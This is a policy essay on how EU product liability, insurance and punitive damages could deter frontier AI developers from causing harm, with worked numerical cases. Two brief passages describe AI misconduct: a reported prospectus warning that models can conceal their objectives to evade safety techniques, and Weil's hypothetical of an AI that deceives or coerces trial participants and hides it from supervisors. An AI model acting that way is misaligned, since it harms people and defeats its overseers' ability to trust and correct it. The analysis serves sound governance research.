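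In February 2023, almost 13 years after the discovery, the same court awarded larger sums to 13 women, averaging €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* reports another judgment that awarded 605 women a similar average. In May 2023, France's highest court issued a final ruling confirming TÜV's liability, but thousands of individual assessments were still under way.

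Women who sued elsewhere did worse. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* reports that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts dismissed claims. According to EuropaWire (2023), a German court rejected the last claim in Germany in September 2023.

A claim against a frontier developer could move faster. The women had to prove that a certifier was at fault for failing to notice PIP's fraud, whereas the families in the pathogen case could sue the manufacturer itself, if it was still solvent, without proving fault. But the main argument in court would probably be whether the model was defective, and that alone could take years to resolve. In the PIP case, nobody seriously disputed that the company had used the wrong gel.

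Chatbot users could face the same problem as the 6,205 women whose claims were rejected, because users may not know which model they were using on a particular day. A developer can change the model behind an app without the user noticing. The disclosure rules should help if the developer still has the records.

### Suing a developer in the United States

Many frontier developers are American, and someone injured in Europe would rather not sue them in California. That person can instead sue the developer's importer or authorised representative in the EU. The European Commission says legislators made importers liable in 1985 because enforcing a claim against a producer outside Europe would present consumers with "insurmountable difficulties".

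If an American developer supplies its chatbot to Europeans through an Irish subsidiary, the subsidiary is the most likely importer. The AI Act also requires developers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before they supply a general-purpose model there. The product liability directive defines an authorised representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer, which seems broad enough to include one appointed under the AI Act. If there is neither an importer nor a representative, a company that handles at least two of the warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch of the product is liable under Article 8 of the directive. This does not help someone injured by a model that customers use over the internet, because no company does those tasks.

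Under EU jurisdiction rules, a family can sue the subsidiary where it is based or where the injury happened, and can enforce the judgment in any member state. But the subsidiary may have little money of its own, so a family claiming hundreds of millions needs to sue the parent company. EU law mostly leaves jurisdiction over non-EU companies to national rules. German and French courts can generally hear a claim if the injury happened in their country, so jurisdiction should not be the main obstacle.

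Collecting the money could be harder. No treaty obliges American courts to enforce European judgments, because the United States has signed but not ratified the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention. Claimants have to rely on state law instead. Most states, including California, enforce foreign judgments for money unless there is a reason to refuse, such as an unfair trial or a lack of jurisdiction over the defendant. These laws exclude fines and penalties, but an ordinary award of compensation has a good chance of being enforced. The claimants would still have to go to court a second time, and the developer could prolong that case.

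A developer with a large European business has a simpler reason to pay, because creditors can seize its EU bank accounts and the money its European customers owe it. Non-payment is a greater risk when a developer has few customers or assets there.

### What a lawsuit costs before judgment

A company gives less weight to a payment due in 13 years than to one due next year. By then, the people who chose the safeguards may have left and the company may be insolvent. A judgment in 2035 about a model from 2027 would also come too late to help its developer much in designing the models of 2035.

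Some legal rules reduce the effect of delay. German courts add interest from the day the lawsuit reaches the defendant, and French courts can order provisional payments, as the Toulon court did less than four years after inspectors discovered the PIP fraud.

A lawsuit can also hurt a developer long before it is decided. The developer has to pay lawyers and take engineers away from their work to reconstruct what a model did. A court may order it to disclose test results it would rather keep private, and customers and investors may read about the hearing. The European Commission noted in 2018 that most claims settle out of court, and interpreted this as a sign that producers "fear" the directive and would rather avoid a trial. The 2022 assessment similarly found that producers keep settlements confidential to protect their reputations.

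Confidential settlements also limit a claim's effect on other developers. Article 19 requires member states to publish final judgments from appeal and supreme courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database, but neither duty covers settlements. If a developer settles confidentially with a family after a safeguard fails, its rivals may never learn that their own models have the same flaw.

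These early effects of a lawsuit probably matter most in the chatbot case, where the public might never hear about the death otherwise. An outbreak that killed 10,000 people would be front-page news anyway, and police and regulators would demand the developer's records within days. Lawsuits would add relatively little to the bad publicity, so their main additional threat would be compensation, which delay weakens most.

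## Whether developers and their insurers could pay

Liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. If its money would run out after compensating half the victims of an outbreak, it has no financial reason to prevent harm to the other half. Lawyers and economists call such a company judgment-proof.

### Why a company with limited assets takes less care

Steven Shavell, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In his model, a company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that causes a loss of L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a company whose assets A are smaller than L can lose only A. If it cares only about its average result, it minimises x + p(x)A, so it takes only as much care as it would if the accident caused a loss of A. In Shavell's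 example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000.

Suppose a model could contribute to an outbreak that leads to €1 billion in claims. The developer can spend €0.5 million on a filter, or €3.5 million on the filter and a system that monitors accounts. The table shows the cost of the safeguards plus the damages that companies of different sizes can expect to pay.

| Safeguards | Chance of outbreak | Developer with €50 billion | Developer with €400 million | Developer with €20 million |
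|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | €20 million | €8 million | €0.4 million |
| Filter | 1% | €10.5 million | €4.5 million | €0.7 million |
| Filter and monitoring | 0.4% | €7.5 million | €5.1 million | €3.6 million |

The richest developer can pay the whole €1 billion, so it buys both safeguards, which is also best for society. The developer with €400 million buys only the filter. Monitoring would cost it €3 million and prevent €6 million of expected harm, but would save it only €2.4 million in expected damages. The smallest developer buys nothing.

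Limited assets also affect whether a developer releases a model at all. The smallest developer would release this model without safeguards for a profit of €1 million, even though the expected harm would be €20 million.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care is not liable. If proper care meant both safeguards, the developer with €400 million would buy them for €3.5 million, since buying only the filter would leave it with an expected cost of €4.5 million. The directive's defect requirement works partly like a negligence rule, so it could make a medium-sized developer more careful than pure strict liability would.

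*On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) distinguishes care that costs money from the non-monetary care Shavell considered. If a company spends money on safety and then goes bankrupt, its creditors bear part of the cost, because they would otherwise have received that money. With a 1% chance of bankruptcy, this reduces the company's expected cost of safety spending by about 1%, which hardly changes the result.

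### How many deaths a rich developer could pay for

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. That ranking implies that Anthropic held at least tens of billions of euros.

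EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of the loss probably did not come from running the business, because revenue over the same period was $16.3 billion and Williams notes that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter. The loss therefore may not mean that the money will run out.

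Take €50 billion as a round figure for what a rich developer could pay. The number of deaths that would exhaust it depends on national award levels:

- At €20,000 per death, it would cover 2.5 million deaths.
- At €100,000 per death, it would cover 500,000.
- At €500,000 per death, it would cover 100,000.

The pathogen case, with 10,000 deaths, is well below all three limits. Even at €500,000 per death, the families' claims would total €5 billion, a tenth of the money available to pay them. A developer this rich therefore cannot ignore the pathogen case by assuming that the claims would bankrupt it.

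Survivors' claims lower these limits. If there were 100 survivors for every death, each with €3,000 in medical bills and lost wages, their claims would add €300,000 per death. If compensation for the death itself were €100,000, the money would run out after 125,000 deaths instead of 500,000.

Other creditors could lower the limits further. Williams reports that Anthropic has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. Its suppliers would want compensation if it stopped paying. Suppose a bankrupt developer had €50 billion and owed €20 billion to victims and €200 billion to suppliers, all ranking equally. Each creditor would receive about 23% of its claim, so the victims would get roughly €4.5 billion even though the developer's cash exceeded their claims.

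However, a developer's owners could lose more than the company's cash. Bankruptcy usually wipes out the shareholders, so they also lose the value of all future profits. The owners of a highly valued developer should therefore want to avoid even a disaster whose damages exceed what the company could pay.

Beyond that point, further damages would not increase the developer's losses. A safeguard that would limit a pandemic to one million deaths instead of 50 million might save the developer no money, because either outcome would bankrupt it. Many safeguards that prevent a small outbreak would also prevent a large one, so the developer may still buy them. But it has no financial reason to pay for a precaution that helps only in the very worst cases. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus of existential risks to humanity, and no one could claim damages after human extinction.

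### Small developers and subsidiaries

A startup with €20 million would run out of money after paying compensation of €100,000 for each of 200 deaths. A startup close to failure has even less to lose, since its creditors would bear most of any new liability. Its owners might reasonably choose to release a risky model if the alternative was to close.

Small companies are a concern because an attacker needs only one model with weak safeguards. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a company with €20 million is unlikely to have trained one from scratch. It could more easily adapt a capable model that someone else had published. If a court found that the company had introduced the defect that caused the harm, the victims might be able to recover only its €20 million.

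A rich group could also try to limit its liability by putting a risky model into a subsidiary with few assets. The directive makes this fairly difficult, because Article 4 counts a company as the manufacturer if it develops the model, has it developed or puts its own name on it. A parent that trained the model therefore remains liable even if a subsidiary sells it. But if the subsidiary developed the model and sold it under its own brand, victims who wanted to hold the parent liable would have to persuade a court to disregard the separation between the companies, which European courts do only in exceptional cases. Shavell lists extending liability to parent companies as a possible remedy, and expects it to reduce risk to the extent that the parent has assets of its own and can control the subsidiary.

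### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI let users chat with AI versions of celebrities and fictional characters. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families followed. The company agreed early in 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent. On 12 October, it filed for Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising or selling an insolvent company under court supervision. It still faced private lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm, and investigations by American states and foreign regulators, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

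Character.AI's finances suggest that the lawsuits were not the main cause of its bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises figures from the chief executive's declaration, as reported by 404 Media. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025 and about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026. Its revenue from all sources had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have been losing money even without the lawsuits.

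The claims do seem to have contributed. In a court application, the company said that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had helped leave it without enough cash. Character.AI's public explanation, in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), referred to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Neither statement gives the cost of the lawsuits. The lawsuits may also have had indirect effects, such as making investors less willing to fund the company's losses or prompting safety changes that drove users away.

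The remaining claimants may well receive only part of what they are owed. Egypt Independent reports that the company had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports more than $50 million in debt. Character.AI announced a winning bid of over $32 million for the platform and another of $20 million from Disney, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The larger bid includes only $24.7 million in cash. As of 5 December, the court had not approved either sale, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

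Character.AI asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the families generally cannot pursue the buyers and have to seek a share of the proceeds, which normally go first to secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month before it filed. At that rate, it would lose over $20 million more by 31 December, when it plans to complete the sales. Any liability insurance could improve the families' position.

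Some families may be able to sue a defendant richer than the developer. Harrison Dupré reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) that Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders. Google had paid Character.AI $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought the founders back to Google. A family suing under the EU directive might not have this option, because the directive does not make founders and business partners liable merely for profiting from the product.

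Character.AI also lost value quickly. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, but the two winning bids in 2026 totalled little more than $52 million. A developer that appears able to pay damages when it designs a model may be unable to pay them by the time a court awards them.

### How insurance affects safety

Insurance can make more money available for victims, but whether it makes developers more careful depends on how insurers set the price. In the example above, an insurer that covered the full €1 billion would expect to pay out €20 million if the developer had no safeguards and €4 million if it had both. If the premium matched the expected payout, even the smallest developer would save €16 million in premiums by spending €3.5 million on safeguards, assuming both figures are annual. If the insurer charged every developer €10 million because it could not judge their safeguards, a developer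 would save nothing on premiums by adding safeguards.

Shavell, too, concluded that compulsory insurance leads companies to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care, but can make companies less careful if insurers cannot. He also found that companies with too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause often have little reason to buy cover voluntarily, because much of the premium pays for losses that they would otherwise leave to the victims. He adds in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that financial requirements may keep some of these companies out of an activity when it would be better to let them take part.

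An insurer of frontier models could observe quite a lot. It could hire experts to attack the safeguards, inspect the controls on dangerous requests, and require the developer to report incidents. It could refuse to cover a model that failed a test, or exclude claims if the developer switched off its monitoring. These conditions would work like private regulation, and an insurer with money at stake would have a reason to enforce them.

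Insurers would find misalignment much harder to assess. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If the developer cannot tell whether a model has a hidden goal, an insurer can hardly offer a lower premium for removing it.

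### What insurers offer

Insurers have responded to AI partly by excluding it from coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for some of its policies that would apply to almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to offer exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at that point.

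Other companies sell policies for AI. Armilla, a startup working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched one in 2025 that covers legal claims if an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. Such policies could reward good safeguards, but their coverage limits have generally been in the tens of millions of dollars or less. The policies mostly suit businesses that use AI and might face a claim over a bad answer or a data leak.

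Frontier developers need far more cover. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. At €100,000 per death, $300 million would compensate for fewer than 3,000 deaths. The insurance might not pay in the pathogen case, because many liability policies exclude terrorism, and insurers added exclusions for communicable diseases after Covid-19.

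Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reports. It adds that insurers may also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes. Companies have a legal reason to make such warnings broad, since investors can sue them over risks they failed to disclose. But an executive at the insurance broker Aon also said in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, though not an AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurers normally rely on most of their customers not having an accident in the same year, but a flaw in a model used by thousands of businesses could affect them all on the same day.

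A lack of insurance may strengthen deterrence for a rich developer, because it has to risk its own money. But a small developer without insurance has little money to compensate victims and little to lose, so liability gives it only a weak incentive to prevent harm.

### Whether to copy the rules for nuclear power

The directive does not require developers to carry insurance. By contrast, the Paris Convention, a treaty on liability for nuclear accidents, requires nuclear operators in much of Western Europe to have insurance or another financial guarantee to cover their liability. Operators are liable without proof of fault, and victims cannot sue their suppliers. Countries may cap an operator's liability, but under amendments in force since 2022, the cap generally cannot be below €700 million. Many of the countries have agreed to add public money if the operator's insurance or guarantee is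 not enough.

Cristian Trout proposed a similar system for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Frontier developers would have strict, exclusive and limited liability for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and would have to insure against that liability. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter regulation. He also argues that the developer that most underestimates a model's dangers is the most likely to release it, and that an insurer with a more realistic estimate could make the release too expensive.

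This system would greatly improve small developers' incentives. A startup with €20 million can currently lose only that sum, but under the nuclear minimum it would need €700 million of cover. If the insurer tied premiums to safety, the startup would have a reason to prevent harm costing far more than its own assets. Victims would also know whom to sue and that there was money to pay them.

A cap at that level would have the opposite effect on a rich developer, for the same reason as the €70 million cap that the 1985 directive allowed. At €100,000 per death, the last 3,000 deaths in the pathogen case would cost the developer nothing. Exclusive liability would also give a business that connects an agent to hospital equipment less reason to be careful, since only the model's developer would have to pay.

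Nuclear power may also be easier to insure than frontier AI. Governments license a limited number of reactors, and inspectors can visit them. An AI developer can change its model every few months, and thousands of companies may connect it to tools that the insurer has never seen. Compulsory nuclear cover has still been tiny compared with the cost of the worst accidents. Before the 2011 disaster, Japan required financial security of ¥120 billion for a plant the size of Fukushima Daiichi. Compensation has since exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and the operator survived only with the government's help.

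Germany's rule for nuclear operators seems a better model for AI. They must have financial security of up to €2.5 billion but remain liable for any damage above that. An equivalent rule would make small frontier developers obtain cover without reducing what rich ones have to pay. But insurers might refuse to sell it, and the law would then effectively ban small developers from the market. That might be reasonable for models that could help cause a disease outbreak, but not for every app that uses AI.

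Compulsory insurance without a cap on liability would fit the directive, which does not expressly forbid it. A cap would conflict with Article 15, so the EU would have to change the law to copy the Paris Convention in full.

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the state provide compulsory insurance for losses that no private insurer would cover, and charge developers a fee based on risk. Suppose a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing €10 trillion of damage in a year. No developer could pay €10 trillion, but a rich one could pay the expected annual loss of €100 million. Because the developer would pay the fee before any disaster, it would have a reason to reduce the risk of damage greater than its assets.

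The main problem is estimating the risk. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and use a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. But honest experts can still disagree. If some put the annual risk at one in a million and others at one in 10,000, the fee could be anywhere from €10 million to €1 billion. The fee would also need to fall when a developer adopted a useful safeguard, or it would raise money without rewarding safety. Trout would use the revenue to help fund safety research, which might eventually improve the estimates.

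### Compensation schemes

Article 8 of the directive lets member states use existing compensation schemes, or set up new ones, for victims who cannot obtain compensation because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, or because nobody is liable under the directive. Under Article 8, these schemes should preferably not rely on public revenue, but no country has to have one.

These schemes could help a small developer's victims a lot without making the developer any more careful. If taxpayers fund a scheme, the developer pays no more than it would without one. A flat levy on AI companies has almost the same weakness, because a careful company pays as much as a careless one. A levy based on safety tests would give each company a reason to improve, but the authority that set it would face the same measurement problems as an insurer.

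If an accident at an American nuclear plant costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the country's large commercial reactors have to contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. This gives each operator a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. A European scheme could similarly make frontier developers contribute when one of them could not pay its victims. They might then share information about dangerous flaws, or press regulators to act against a careless rival. The careless rival would still have little reason to change unless the scheme also charged it more before an accident.

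## How much expected damages change spending on safety

Even a developer that could pay every claim has to decide how much to spend on avoiding them. The earlier model of how limited assets weaken care applies here too, with x as the developer's spending on safety and p(x) as the remaining chance of a disaster. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) assumes that each extra euro lowers that chance by less than the one before.

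Suppose a developer spends x on safety, and the probability of a disaster is then p(x). Let H be the total harm to society if the disaster happens, and D the damages the developer would then expect to pay. Society does best if the developer minimises x + p(x)H, but a developer that cares only about money minimises x + p(x)D.

The internalised share is the expected cost of liability to the developer, divided by the expected harm to society. Because p(x) multiplies both, the share is simply D/H. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, D depends on the chance that someone sues and on whether the company's assets cover the harm. For a rich developer facing claims under the directive, it is more useful to break the share down like this:

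internalised share = (damages ÷ harm) × (chance of paying) × (discount for delay)

The developer's share of the harm is the product of three factors, so it can be very small even if each factor is only moderately low. If each were one half, the developer would bear an eighth of the harm.

### The pathogen case in numbers

Comparing damages with harm requires a monetary value for each death. Economists usually derive this value from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay €350 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay €3.5 million to prevent one expected death. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* advises governments not to adjust such values for the victims' age or, with a possible exception for cancer, for the type of risk. A death in an outbreak therefore counts the same as any other. At €3.5 million each,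 a round number for illustration, the outbreak's 10,000 deaths come to €35 billion.

The other inputs are also assumptions, although the history of product liability gives some idea of what is plausible:

- Courts award an average of €150,000 per death, or €1.5 billion in total. National law sets the amounts.
- The families have a 50% chance of success. Claimants won about 60% of the cases the Commission found under the old directive, but these families would have to prove what a model contributed to a crime. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also expects difficulty in interpreting what a "defect" is in complex, adaptive systems.
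- The developer pays after nine years. Women in the PIP breast implant litigation waited roughly four to 13 years.
- The developer discounts future payments at 10% a year, so €1 due in nine years costs it about 42 cents today.

Together, these reduce €1.5 billion to about €0.32 billion, which is 0.9% of the harm.

A developer that expects to pay for only 0.9% of the harm can still spend much more than 0.9% of what it should on safety. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of causing the outbreak, and the developer can halve the remaining risk as often as it likes, for €1 million each time. For society, it should do so eight times, because even the eighth halving prevents €1.4 million of expected harm. If the developer does nothing, it expects to pay €3.2 million in damages. The first halving would save it €1.6 million, but the second would save only €0.8 million, so it stops after one and spends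 €1 million instead of €8 million.

The developer therefore spends an eighth of the ideal amount and leaves the risk 128 times as high as it should be. If each halving of the risk cost €2 million, the developer would not pay for any, although seven would still be worth their cost to society. Liability at this level can make a developer adopt very cheap safeguards, but it doesn't give the developer enough reason to adopt many others that are worth far more to society than they cost.

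### The chatbot and agent cases

With the same values, a single death in the chatbot case causes €3.5 million of harm and could lead to a €150,000 award. The family may never connect the death with the chatbot, or may decide that a lawsuit is too expensive. We assume a 25% chance that the family makes a claim, a 60% chance that the claim succeeds, and a delay of three years.

In the agent case, 20 patients die and businesses lose €3 billion. We assume the patients' families have a 60% chance of winning and wait five years. The business losses count as harm but not as damages, because companies have no claim of their own under the directive.

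| | Chatbot case | Pathogen case | Agent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | €3.5 million | €35 billion | €3.07 billion |
| Damages if every claim succeeds | €150,000 | €1.5 billion | €3 million |
| Chance of paying | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| Delay | 3 years | 9 years | 5 years |
| Expected damages in today's money | €17,000 | €318 million | €1.1 million |
| Internalised share | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

The agent case has by far the lowest share, almost entirely because companies cannot claim under the directive. Counting only the deaths would give a share of 1.6%. Claims under contract or negligence law could therefore matter more than the directive in this case. If businesses recovered 1% of their losses through such claims, the developer would owe them €30 million, ten times the awards for all 20 deaths.

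The developer's own legal costs also give it a reason to avoid claims. If it spent €100,000 on lawyers, experts and engineers' time each time a family sued over its chatbot, the share in the chatbot case would rise to 1.0%. Even €50 million of legal costs would hardly change the result in the pathogen case.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the pathogen case, where the original result was 0.9%.

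| Changed assumption | Internalised share |
|---|---|
| Average award of €20,000 | 0.1% |
| Average award of €500,000 | 3.0% |
| 10% chance of success | 0.2% |
| Certain success | 1.8% |
| Payment after 13 years | 0.6% |
| Payment after 3 years | 1.6% |
| Discount rate of 5% | 1.4% |

The size of the awards has the largest effect. Even if every family won and the developer paid on the day of the outbreak, it would pay only 4.3% of the harm (€150,000 of €3.5 million). Faster courts and easier proof would raise expected damages, but not above that share.

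Shavell explains that courts award much less for a death than people would pay to avoid it because damages for death usually replace lost income. This can make sense as insurance, since a child's death, however terrible, does not usually leave the parents needing more money. But it gives companies too little reason to prevent such deaths. He proposes that the company also pay a fine to the state, which would strengthen deterrence without changing what the family receives.

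Possible damages cover more of the harm from illness than from death, because the directive compensates medical bills and lost wages in full. If there are again 100 survivors for every death, each with €3,000 of such losses, they add €3 billion to both the harm and the possible damages, and the overall share rises to 2.5%. This is somewhat too high because it ignores the survivors' suffering.

The claims could also have much less than a 50% chance of succeeding, because many courts may reject them unless the model's advice more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. A developer that expects its safeguards to make only a moderate difference to attackers could reasonably estimate its expected damages at close to zero.

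The law may not deter single deaths better than mass deaths. A commenter on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* suggested that someone who negligently kills one person will be sued by the dependents, while someone who kills a million may not be. That may be true of a disaster that overwhelms the courts. But a lawsuit is almost certain after 10,000 deaths, whereas the family of a single chatbot user may never learn that it has a claim. If that family were certain to sue, the share in the chatbot case would be about 4%, including legal costs. The law therefore deters single deaths better only when someone notices the cause and sues.

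### Why a defect test can stop short of the best safeguards

Under the directive, a developer pays only if its model was defective, and a safer model is less likely to be found defective. Safeguards therefore reduce the developer's chance of losing a case, which makes the directive work partly like a negligence rule. The calculation so far leaves out this effect.

Under such a rule, a company that falls just short of the required care is liable for the whole loss, while one that meets the standard owes nothing. Shavell shows that this sudden drop in liability gives the company a strong reason to meet the standard, even when damages are somewhat lower than the harm. It has no reason to go further, because its liability is already zero.

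In the pathogen example, suppose a court would consider the model safe enough if the developer had halved the risk twice. Meeting that standard costs €2 million. The developer's cheapest alternative is to halve the risk once for €1 million and expect to pay €1.6 million in damages, or €2.6 million in total. The developer therefore meets the standard, halving the risk once more than it would under pure strict liability. A third halving would prevent almost €44 million of expected harm but would not save the developer anything.

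If the court instead required the developer to halve the risk four times, at a cost of €4 million, the developer would save money by halving it only once and facing the lawsuits. With damages this low, a moderate standard would reduce the risk more than a demanding one.

Developers do not know how strong a safeguard a court will expect, and Shavell finds that companies in this position tend to take extra care as a margin of safety. Developers are unlikely to spend much on this extra care when the expected damages are only a few million euros.

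A defect test has little effect on how many models a developer releases or how widely it offers them. Strict liability without such a test might make a dangerous model unprofitable, because the developer would also pay for harm that its precautions didn't prevent. Under a defect test, a developer whose model meets the standard can release it to more people without paying damages for any extra harm that results.

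In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil adds an objection specific to AI. He argues that negligence law would require developers only to use well-established safety practices, although nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. Under the directive, courts can demand more than the industry's usual practice, but they will find it hard to blame a developer for lacking a safeguard that nobody has invented.

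Some American lawyers want to hold AI developers liable without asking whether their designs were reasonable. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, compares advanced AI with blasting, where American law makes companies pay for the harm however careful they were. He admits that courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical injury and property damage, not to financial loss or stolen data. A European version of this rule would give developers a reason to keep improving their safeguards after meeting the usual standard, but the low awards for death would still limit how much they spent.

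### Reasons the incentive could be stronger

A safeguard that prevents routine harms may also prevent a disaster. For example, limits on which computers an agent can control could stop it from deleting a family's photographs and from shutting down a hospital. The developer might pay for these limits to avoid small claims, and they would also protect society from the larger accident.

This argument works better for agents than for chatbots. A filter that recognises suicidal users does not stop a biologist from asking about viruses. Account monitoring could help with both, but the savings from avoiding routine claims may not cover its cost. At the values in the table, preventing one chatbot death saves the developer about €36,000, including legal costs. A €10 million monitoring system would have to prevent about 280 deaths to pay for itself, or 70 if every family sued. Counting prevented non-fatal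 injuries would lower those numbers, but the Commission forecast that the whole reform would add at most about €66 million a year in compensation across all industries.

A finding that one copy of a model is defective could also help everyone else whom the same flaw injured. This matters most in the chatbot case, because other families can learn from a public judgment that they may have a claim, and their lawyers can reuse much of the evidence. If the judgment raised the chance that each family sued from 25% to 100%, the developer's expected cost per death would quadruple. In the pathogen case, one event harms all the victims, and they will probably sue anyway. A second judgment on the same facts makes total damages more uncertain, since the developer may win or lose everything, but does not by itself raise the average.

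A developer could lose much more from harm to its reputation than from paying damages. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) predicts that AI companies will face "countless court fights" over a large paper trail. If a developer is worth €500 billion, a 1% fall in its value costs its owners €5 billion, almost 16 times the expected damages in the pathogen case.

But the directive accounts only for the part of the fall that lawsuits cause, which is likely to be small when the outbreak is already front-page news.

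Reputation also gives developers less reason to prevent harm when the victims are not customers. According to Shavell, companies have reason to make products safer even without liability if buyers can see the risk, because buyers will pay less for a dangerous product. But a customer who uses a model to write software gains little from a filter that protects strangers from a pathogen, and may dislike it if it sometimes blocks harmless questions. The customer's indifference weakens the developer's other incentives, which makes liability more necessary.

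### Reasons the incentive could be weaker

Competition gives developers a reason to release models quickly. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $3.75 million an hour in the first half of 2026, so the expected damages from a 1% chance of the pathogen case equal roughly an hour of its revenue. A developer that delayed a new model would still earn revenue from customers using the old one, but a delay of several weeks for safety tests could easily cost more than the expected damages it avoided.

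The directive applies to every developer that sells in the EU, so liability does not single out a careful company. But a company that delays a release to make it safer still bears the cost of the delay. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that winner-take-most races may distort decisions in ways that liability cannot correct. He also notes that safety research benefits rivals who did not pay for it, so companies will do too little of it even if they are liable for the harm they cause.

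A large legal bill does not necessarily lead to a safer product, because the developer might pass the cost on instead of reducing the risk. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a theoretical model of an AI provider that sells access to companies building products on its AI. Making the provider liable raises safety spending directly but can also reduce it indirectly, and the net effect depends on the form of the safety-related costs. In one case, the provider charges higher fees and no company changes its safety spending.

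Managers may also underestimate the chance of rare events. If a developer believes that the chance of an outbreak is 0.1% when it is really 1%, it expects a tenth of the damages it should and behaves as though the internalised share were 0.09%. Frontier developers seem to take the possibility of a disaster seriously. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning for the backlash to a catastrophic incident, most likely a cyberattack. But executives can be sure that some company's model will cause a disaster and still underestimate the chance that it will be their own.

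Liability also does nothing to deter catastrophes after which nobody could collect damages. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from scenarios where the losses would be too large to compensate.

Harms that lead to no damages can greatly reduce expected damages as a share of expected harm across all severe harms. Suppose that, besides the 1% chance of the pathogen case, the model has a 0.01% chance of causing a €10 trillion catastrophe for which nobody can collect damages. The catastrophe adds €1 billion to expected harm and nothing to expected damages, so the share falls from 0.9% to about 0.2%.

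### Punitive damages for near misses

The economists Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should order a company to pay more than the harm when it had a significant chance of escaping liability. According to *Deterrence and Damages*, if a company pays in only one case out of four, the usual recommendation is to make it pay four times the harm.

Multiplying damages does not work well in the pathogen case. A court would have to multiply them by about 110 to offset the low awards, the 50% chance of success and the nine-year delay. The developer would then owe €165 billion, which is probably more than even a very rich developer has.

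Weil proposes to collect the money earlier, when a model causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages would be $10 million.

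The court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. It therefore awards each participant another $20 million in punitive damages. The developer then has to take the larger risk into account, even though the catastrophe never happened.

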